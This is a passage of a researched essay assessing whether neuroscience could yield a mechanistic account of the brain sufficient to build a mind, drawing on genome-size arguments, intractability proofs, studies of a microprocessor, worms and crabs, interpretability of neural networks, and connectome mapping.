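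But 59 terabytes is the brain's capacity, and nobody knows how much of it a person uses. A person would have to store about 62 kilobytes every second, awake or asleep, to fill it by the age of thirty. That is roughly twenty pages of text per second. A brain with randomly set synapses would also take 59 terabytes to describe, even though it would know nothing. The ratio of 76,000 to one therefore doesn't measure how much experience matters relative to genes. A few megabytes of inherited structure could matter more than terabytes of synaptic detail.

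The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for inherited structure in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn these things, so evolution must have built much of the necessary wiring into them. In a large brain, however, the wiring is too complex for the genome to specify connection by connection. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck", and argues that the genome instead encodes rules for connecting types of cell. He thinks such rules may be simpler and more general than the circuits they produce.

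Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024). They trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the connection weights of a much larger one. They could compress several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more, and the regenerated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any learning. These were modest networks on standard tests, much simpler than a colt's brain, but they show that a short set of wiring rules can encode a skill.

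If animals owe much of their ability to inherited wiring, as Zador argues, an engineer who knew only the brain's learning rule might build something that learned far too slowly or learned the wrong things. To be enough to build a mind, a mechanistic account would also have to include the starting structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, though the account could still be short.

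### A million lines of code

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to work out roughly how much code a simulated brain would need. He started with about 800 megabytes, as Ganapati reports, and estimated that removing repetition and compressing the rest would leave 50 megabytes. He assigned half of this to the brain. Those 25 megabytes would be about a million lines of code, fewer than many commercial programs contain. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, later one of Bartol's co-authors, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

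In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers argues that the genome is only the data, and that the program is development, the long process of cells dividing, signaling to one another and responding to their surroundings. He gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's reckoning. Biologists can't work out its function from its sequence. They had to change the amount of one protein and measure the effect on others, and found that RHEB helps control how cells multiply by interacting with several other proteins. A simulation that started from the genome would need this kind of knowledge for every protein involved in building a brain.

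Myers also complained that nobody could yet predict from a protein's sequence how it folds. That part of his argument is out of date, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020. But a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living cell, so his main point, that nobody can run a genome as if it were software, still holds.

Kurzweil replied in 2010 that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He had used the genome to put a limit on how complicated the brain's design could be, in answer to people who thought a simulation would need trillions of lines of code. This is the best reply to Myers, and it mostly succeeds. Development needs a living cell and a womb, but neither seems to supply a wiring plan. Embryos carried by unrelated surrogate mothers, for instance, grow normal brains. The chemistry that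 turns genes into tissue also builds livers, so it adds little that is specific to the brain.

An engineer might not have to simulate the brain's development to build a mind. People built mechanical heart pumps by working out what a heart does, without simulating how one grows from an embryo. If neuroscientists knew the structure of a newborn's brain and its learning rule, the engineer could specify both directly, and the proteins that produced them would matter only where they affect how neurons compute.

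Still, Kurzweil's limit applies to the length of the design, not the effort of finding it. The evolved circuit of 37 logic gates also had a very short description, yet it baffled its investigators. Engineers could manage a million lines of code once they knew what to write, but they can learn very little about that from the genome.

### Turing's Wager

In the paper that proposed educating a child machine, Turing also made an argument that people now use against attempts to work out how the brain works. He had written a short program for a computer in Manchester that took in one number and returned another. He defied anyone to work out from its answers what it would return for numbers they had not tried, even given a thousand years. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the brain, which has tens of thousands of inputs and does far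 more complicated calculations than any one programmer could write. By this argument, twenty years won't be enough to work out the brain's calculations.

Turing used the program to defend the idea of a thinking machine. Some people had argued that humans can't be machines because nobody can find the laws that govern their behaviour. He used it to show that a machine's laws can be just as hard to find, so failing to find them in people doesn't show that they aren't machines. His example still raises a problem for brain science, although he intended it for a different argument.

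Someone taking up Turing's challenge sees only the numbers that go into the program and come out. Neuroscientists can look inside the brain, and Thwaites and colleagues accept that this helps, just as measuring the charges in the Manchester computer while it ran would help. They also accept that supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. They remain pessimistic because someone has to think of the equations first, and because there are so many candidates. Even Turing's short program could have more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Three of the most requested search terms in a Cambridge database of brain equations were "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", and nobody has an equation for any of them.

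Counting the candidates shows only that a blind search would fail, and scientists rarely search blindly. Suppose a machine has ten parts and each part could have any of a thousand designs. That makes 10³⁰ possible machines, but an investigator who can test each part separately needs at most 10,000 tests. So whether researchers can study the brain's parts one at a time matters much more than the number of candidates for the whole brain.

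Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that scientists must give up the assumption that they can understand and duplicate complex cognitive systems by reverse engineering. Reverse engineering assumes what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, which means that interactions are strong within parts and weak between them. Engineers design cars this way, but the brain didn't evolve this way. Its parts evolved together, and one function may be spread over many regions, while one region may serve several functions. Schierwagen also questions the idea, on which Markram's Blue Brain depended, that the cortex consists of repeated columns doing much the same calculation.

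That conclusion is too strong for the evidence he gives. Interactions between parts make a system harder to analyse, but they vary in degree. Researchers have understood many evolved systems with interacting parts, such as the heart and the immune system, well enough to intervene in them. His argument is more convincing about an adult brain's learned content, which experience has spread across billions of synapses. A learning rule, by contrast, could be the same at every synapse. Thwaites and colleagues themselves recommend looking for basic principles of how the cortex works, since these would narrow the candidates for everything else.

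Better data might not solve the problem by itself. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a paper by Patricia Rich and colleagues, *How Hard is Cognitive Science?*. The paper concludes that even with complete, error-free observations, working out which mental processes produced the behaviour would be hard. But this result, like Turing's challenge, starts from behaviour, so it gives psychologists a good reason to want help from people who can examine the brain directly.

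### The intractability proof

The most formal argument that building a mind is infeasible comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They present a proof that human-like cognition cannot feasibly be created by learning from data. They grant, among other things, that cognition is a form of computation and that some program for it exists, but they claim that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time.

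They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The data are perfect, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

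Let *s* be a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, a program choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat this by a small margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. Her method doesn't have to work every time, but Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can meet these requirements in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, the usual standard for a tractable problem.

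Their proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of *n* bits with a single-bit answer. They are promised that either a small, fast program predicts the answer perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must determine which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so she can't have such a method.

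The disputed step is where her method receives the examples from the puzzle. She only needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on whatever data the puzzle contains. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* stands for human behaviour in the informal argument and for almost any distribution in the proof. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules, and the scenes people look at contain objects with edges and surfaces. A method could exploit this structure and still fail completely on the puzzle.

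Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying its reasoning to the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection for testing image recognition, instead of to human behaviour. The same reasoning then "proves" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which computers learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate, and computer scientists have known of similar results since the 1980s.

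One could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, since people can carry out any calculation with enough paper. For example, a person could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no method could learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that people can do very little of this in their heads, and that a system can fail to predict a secret code and still be human-like. To repair the proof, someone would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard even for a method with well-chosen built-in assumptions. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

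Guerzhoy is right about the disputed step, so the theorem is no argument against building a mind. Even if it were sound, it would be about the difficulty of finding a mind from examples of behaviour alone, which are all Dr. Ingenia has. An engineer with a mechanistic account of the brain would already know a starting structure and a learning rule that work on human experience. Children show that such a combination exists.

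Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth, or computer scientists are wrong to believe, as most do, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. This makes it hard to believe that the task is impossible in practice for every process, but it doesn't show that engineers can do the same by 2046, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

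### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that even a perfect understanding of the brain's parts could not lead to a machine that thinks. In their view, minds are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, because minds exist in open-ended surroundings where past behaviour isn't a reliable sample of future behaviour. They reject the reply that computers can simulate any physical process and neural networks can approximate almost any function. They also reject rising test scores as evidence, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their systems to the tests.

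Leaked questions can explain some high test scores, but not the solution of a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved before. A more basic weakness in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that capturing a system could mean either predicting exactly what it will do or reproducing the way it generally behaves. No weather model can predict whether it will rain in Lyon on a particular afternoon next year, but a good one produces storms and dry spells that behave like real ones. Similarly, a machine with human-level cognition has to respond sensibly to its own circumstances, which people do without being able to predict one another. It doesn't have to predict what any actual person will do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore stronger against recovering a particular work, such as a symphony that a dead composer never wrote, than against building a machine that can compose.

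### Copying a brain without understanding it

A brain emulation would avoid most of these disputes because it needs no theory of the brain, and it might have human-level cognition as soon as it started running. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, thought that building a mind this way would lead to much less than building one through understanding.

In a 2012 interview, Korb said that the difficulty of going from human-level AI to something substantially better would depend on how people had reached human level. If they had made breakthroughs in design, he expected AI to go on improving itself rapidly. If they had mimicked extremely fine recordings of a brain, he saw no reason to expect this, and he put the chance of a copy turning itself into something vastly superhuman within five years at approximately zero.

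His reasoning seems sound, though limited. An emulated neuroscientist would know no more about improving a brain than the original did, and changing synapses at random would be more likely to cause a seizure than to improve the emulation's thinking. An engineer who understood the learning rule could try to make it faster, or give it more memory, with some idea of what would happen.

Korb's zero is hard to defend, though. An emulation could run faster on better hardware, and its owners could set a thousand copies of it to work on the problem. They could also do experiments that are impossible on a living person. They could save the emulation's exact state, change one synapse, replay the same minute and compare the results, then restore the original and try another synapse. Neuroscientists with this access might work out the learning rule much sooner than they would from living brains, in which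 case the understanding would come from the emulation.

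## Tests on systems whose every part is known

Scientists already have nearly complete access to a few systems far simpler than a human brain. They know how the parts connect, and in some of these systems they can change one part, rerun the same second of activity and compare the results. If complete information were enough to reveal a mechanism, scientists should understand most of how these systems work by now.

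### A computer chip studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. The resulting wiring map, the chip's connectome, was accurate enough for a simulator that ran the original games while recording the state of every transistor.

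Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can't do after losing it, so they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Losing one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. The chip's transistors carry out elementary operations, such as adding two bits, and some games need a given operation when others don't. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is therefore not dedicated to that game, although the usual reasoning would conclude that it is.

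Jonas and Kording also counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and looked for transistors whose spike rate depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, a dependence neuroscientists call tuning. A few transistors were strongly tuned, but the chip's design showed that the five examined had no direct part in setting the brightness.

The analyses of connectivity did a little better. A clustering algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their wiring, and some of these types matched real roles, such as storing a bit, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Jonas and Kording traced the flow of information with Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. The test correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which collects results. When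 the chip ran the game Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

An engineering student instead learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and then fetches the next one. Every game is a long series of such instructions and uses most of this cycle, so comparing games reveals little about any single step. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, but neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do that.

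The obvious objection is that brains differ from microprocessors. Jonas and Kording list many of the differences, most of which should make the chip easier to understand, since it has few parts, all of one type, and no randomness. But brain regions are probably more specialised than the chip's general-purpose circuits. Damage to the visual cortex impairs sight, so lesions may be more informative in a brain than in a chip.

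I am more persuaded by another objection, that Jonas and Kording applied the methods mechanically. As they acknowledge, someone who suspected that the chip added binary numbers could feed chosen inputs to one part of it and look for the adder. Their study is therefore good evidence against the hope that more data and standard analysis will reveal the brain's mechanism, but much weaker evidence about what scientists with a good hypothesis to test could discover.

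It also gives some support to the idea of copying a brain without understanding it. The wiring diagram was enough to run the games perfectly, but only because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs.

### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

Nobody knows that for the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although scientists have had its wiring for longer than any other animal's. John White and colleagues published a map of its connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reported in 2011 that the map left a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly. It also argued that a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be enough. That year, volunteers started OpenWorm, a project to build a digital worm that moves and behaves like the real one. The neuroscientists surveyed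 in 2024 still didn't expect a full emulation soon.

The map often doesn't show even whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured this directly. They bred worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, a signal passed reliably in 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%.

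Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with gene activity used to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. The simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Many pairs connected by a synapse showed no reliable response, and some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly. The researchers next adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

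Some of the missing signals don't travel through the wiring. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in several other neurons. To reach three of these through the wiring, a signal would need two or three steps, across synapses that appear in only one of the four worms whose connectomes the team compared. The three responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals outside their synapses. RID seems to release small proteins that drift through the tissue to any neuron with the right receptor. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way.

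The comparison is slightly biased against the connectome, because the simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and how neurons respond. The added genes also made the worms unusually sluggish. Drifting chemicals may matter less in a large brain, where they have farther to travel. But the result for RID doesn't depend on the simulation, and it shows that even a perfect map of synapses would leave out part of how this animal's neurons communicate.

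Newer models draw on more than the wiring. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body that can wriggle towards food. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and tests the model by stimulating those neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues had done in live worms. The simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) leaves out the drifting chemicals. Its neurons fall into different groups from those in the measured signals, although the simulated and measured sets of neurons don't match exactly.

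Randi and colleagues' atlas predicted which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm better than the connectome did. But the atlas only records which neurons influence which, and doesn't explain what the worm's nervous system computes. Researchers have had the connectome for forty years and still have no mechanistic account of this animal with 302 neurons, so a human connectome probably wouldn't quickly lead to a mechanistic account of the human brain.

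### Many settings, one rhythm

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 neurons that moves its stomach muscles, is one of the best-understood circuits in biology. About a third of them produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts in a fixed order. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (2011) describes how researchers worked out the connections between these neurons by recording from inside them and removing cells from the circuit.

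We already have a mechanistic account of the circuit's rhythm. One neuron fires in bursts without prompting. It is electrically connected to two others, so all three burst together and inhibit the rest of the circuit. When the burst ends, the inhibited neurons rebound and fire in turn. The strength of the inhibition and the neurons' own electrical properties determine when each one fires. Then the first three burst again.

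It contains no measurements, though, and Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in 2004 why adding them is difficult. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit with different synapse strengths and different electrical properties in each cell. Hundreds of thousands produced a rhythm like a real animal's, and some of these had very different settings from one another. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) found the same in another set of model circuits. They all fired in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the allowed range.

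A researcher who measures each property in many crabs and averages the results could therefore end up with a circuit that doesn't work. Suppose the rhythm appears only when two conductances multiply to 12. A crab with conductances of 2 and 6 produces the rhythm, and so does a crab with 6 and 2. Averaging the two crabs gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the averaged circuit produces no rhythm.

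A "thorough account" of the circuit could mean the principle that all crabs share or the exact settings of one crab. An engineer building a working circuit needs the principle and any one set of values that works. Predicting how a particular crab will react to a drug may require that crab's own values, because circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can respond differently to a disturbance. The response also depends on the type of disturbance. In the simulations in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical currents.

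This is mildly encouraging for the forecast. If human brains also reach similar results with different settings, neuroscientists may not have to measure every synapse to learn how brains work. But they also can't confirm a model just by showing that it reproduces recorded activity, since many wrong settings would pass the same test. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) partly addresses this problem by using machine learning to find the whole range of settings that fit the data. It applies the method to a model of the crab circuit with 31 parameters.

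### Two functions rebuilt by hand

Artificial networks remove the problem of measurement. Researchers can read every weight exactly, and they can delete a neuron, rerun the network and put the neuron back.

In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues analysed part of InceptionV1, a network that recognises what is in a photograph. Some of its neurons, called curve detectors, each respond to curves facing a particular way. The team found from the weights that these neurons combine signals from neurons in earlier layers that detect short lines. Lines that run along the curve excite the curve detector, and lines at the wrong angle inhibit it. The team then wrote the weights for new curve detectors by hand, without training, and these responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

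Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, went further with a network that adds numbers as if on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 makes 2, because counting starts again after 6. Mathematicians write this as 5 + 4 ≡ 2 (mod 7). The network was a very small transformer, the type behind today's language models, and its clock had 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of them right. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking.

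They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To add *a* and *b* on a clock with *P* hours, it gives each possible answer *c* a score close to

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Each *k* is a frequency, the number of times the wave repeats around the clock, and α*ₖ* is how much that wave counts. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, with the single frequency *k* = 1, the score is cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7).

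| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The score peaks at 2 because 9 and 2 are exactly one full turn apart. The network starts with the sines and cosines of the two separate angles and combines them using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, so it never has to calculate 9.

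On a clock with 113 hours, a single slow wave would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network therefore adds together five waves, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. When they replaced the network's output with the formula, the error on new sums fell to about a fifth of its original value. The account is about as complete as any mechanistic account of a trained network, and it meets Paton's test of being able to build the thing being explained.

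Multiplication on the same kind of clock took much longer to explain, even though the networks are just as small and open to inspection. Researchers broke the weights down into the waves that suit addition, and seemed to find every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the choice of waves. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On the seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 on this clock.

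So researchers had all the data for multiplication years before they had the right way of looking at it. Even for addition, different training settings can produce different mechanisms, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, much as different crabs produce the same rhythm with different neural settings. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers all the mechanisms for addition.

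### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody has rebuilt one by hand. In late 2025, Anthropic still wrote on its interpretability research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic (2025) described its approach as identifying features, the understandable building blocks of a model's computations, and then tracing the circuits through which they interact.

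Researchers had mostly given up on using single neurons as the building blocks, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-describe a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at just one layer with such a description typically made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

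In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each one's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

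Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

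Goodfire also tested how good written descriptions of neurons are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave the descriptions to another AI model, which could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They then deleted neurons and had the other model imitate the neurons' strong activity from the descriptions alone, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This is a much harder test than finding a plausible label, and the descriptions did reasonably well.

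Tests like this matter because plausible labels are easy to produce. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common interpretability methods have the same weakness and can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

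A more specific challenge to Goodfire concerns model size. Tigges and colleagues studied a model made up of many sub-networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models might therefore be harder to explain even if every neuron in them has a clear function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can check whether any of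 this holds for those companies' unpublished models.

The 2–4% of neurons that Cammarata couldn't explain is therefore a poor guide to how much of a large model is still unexplained. Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole. If the work of 2026 holds up, researchers are well on the way to knowing what each neuron does, but they can trace how neurons work together only for fairly small pieces of behaviour. Labels for neurons also don't explain attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

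Two of the leading teams have stopped making a full account their main goal. Nanda's group at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December. Lindsey's main reason was that misbehaving models need investigating now, so the change doesn't show that a full account is out of reach. Partial knowledge is already useful for such work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviour.

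The pace of this research gives the forecast some support. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. The rise to roughly 90% in three years partly reflects different models and a different way of counting, but better tools clearly helped. But interpretability researchers can run thousands of experiments a day on a perfect copy of the system they are studying, and neuroscientists can't do that with a human brain.

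## Mapping and simulating real brains

Neuroscientists have come closest to copying a brain with the fruit fly. They have mapped the connections in its whole brain, and one team has turned the map into a simulation small enough to run on a gaming computer. Comparing this simulation with live flies gives some idea of how much researchers would learn from a map of a mouse or human brain.

### From tissue to wiring map

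Researchers mapping a brain have to follow its axons from end to end, and the thinnest are about 50 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. After preserving the brain, they soak it in a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. They then either cut the tissue into slices with a diamond knife or mill away 5 to 20 nanometres at a time with an ion beam, and use the microscope to photograph each slice or newly exposed surface. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once.

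Software then lines up the photographs, since a slight shift between two of them can make an axon seem to jump into its neighbour. Some neural networks trace each cell from one photograph to the next, and others identify the synapses. The tracing networks sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Even rare errors matter because axons are so long. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick, so a program that lost track once in 10,000 slices would break it in about five places. People therefore check the results, rejoining split neurons and separating merged ones by hand. This proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of electron-microscope maps of mouse brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

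In the finished map, the number and size of the contacts between two cells roughly indicate the strength of their connection, but the map doesn't show the molecules that also determine it. The photographs often miss the direct electrical junctions between neurons, which are only about 2 nanometres wide, and don't show the chemicals that drift between cells, like those that carried RID's signals in the worm.

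Nobody can map the same brain twice to see what learning changed, but maps of several worms suggest how much wiring can vary. Although worms have unusually uniform nervous systems, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Expansion microscopy can supply some of the missing chemistry. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. They can then label particular proteins, including those that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects, but they imaged only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, in 6.5 hours.

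### The maps so far

White and colleagues took 15 years to map the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult female fly's brain. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing, or roughly half an hour per neuron. In 2018, another team needed about 11 hours for each of the 120 neurons it reconstructed.

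Researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together contain about 166,000 neurons. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system. Google helped make it, and Januszewski and Jain presented it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (September 2026). The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, so researchers can now trace a pathway from the eye to the neurons that move the legs in a single animal's map.

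Researchers have mapped much less of any mammal's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of around 75,000 of these neurons in the living mouse, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes, so researchers can compare a neuron's activity with its connections. By January 2025, people had corrected the reconstructed axons of only about 1,700 neurons.

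The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, from a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024. Their software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. The original release included only 104 corrected cells. Even a perfect reconstruction would have left most long connections incomplete, because they extend beyond the block.

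In *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, a Chinese article from September 2026, Liu Xia reported that researchers had made the most detailed map yet of the mouse motor cortex. They divided the area into 16 subregions and combined 547 experiments that traced where each part sends its signals. Such a map helps neuroscientists decide where to look, but it isn't a connectome because it doesn't show which neurons connect to which.

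### The size of the job in mice and humans

The human sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate a whole one would produce

$$1.4 \text{ petabytes} \times 1{,}200{,}000 \approx 1.7 \text{ million petabytes} = 1.7 \text{ zettabytes}.$$

This is about a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at around 16 zettabytes. But they cite a compression method that shrinks such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. At that maximum, about 13 exabytes would remain, which a few large data centres could hold.

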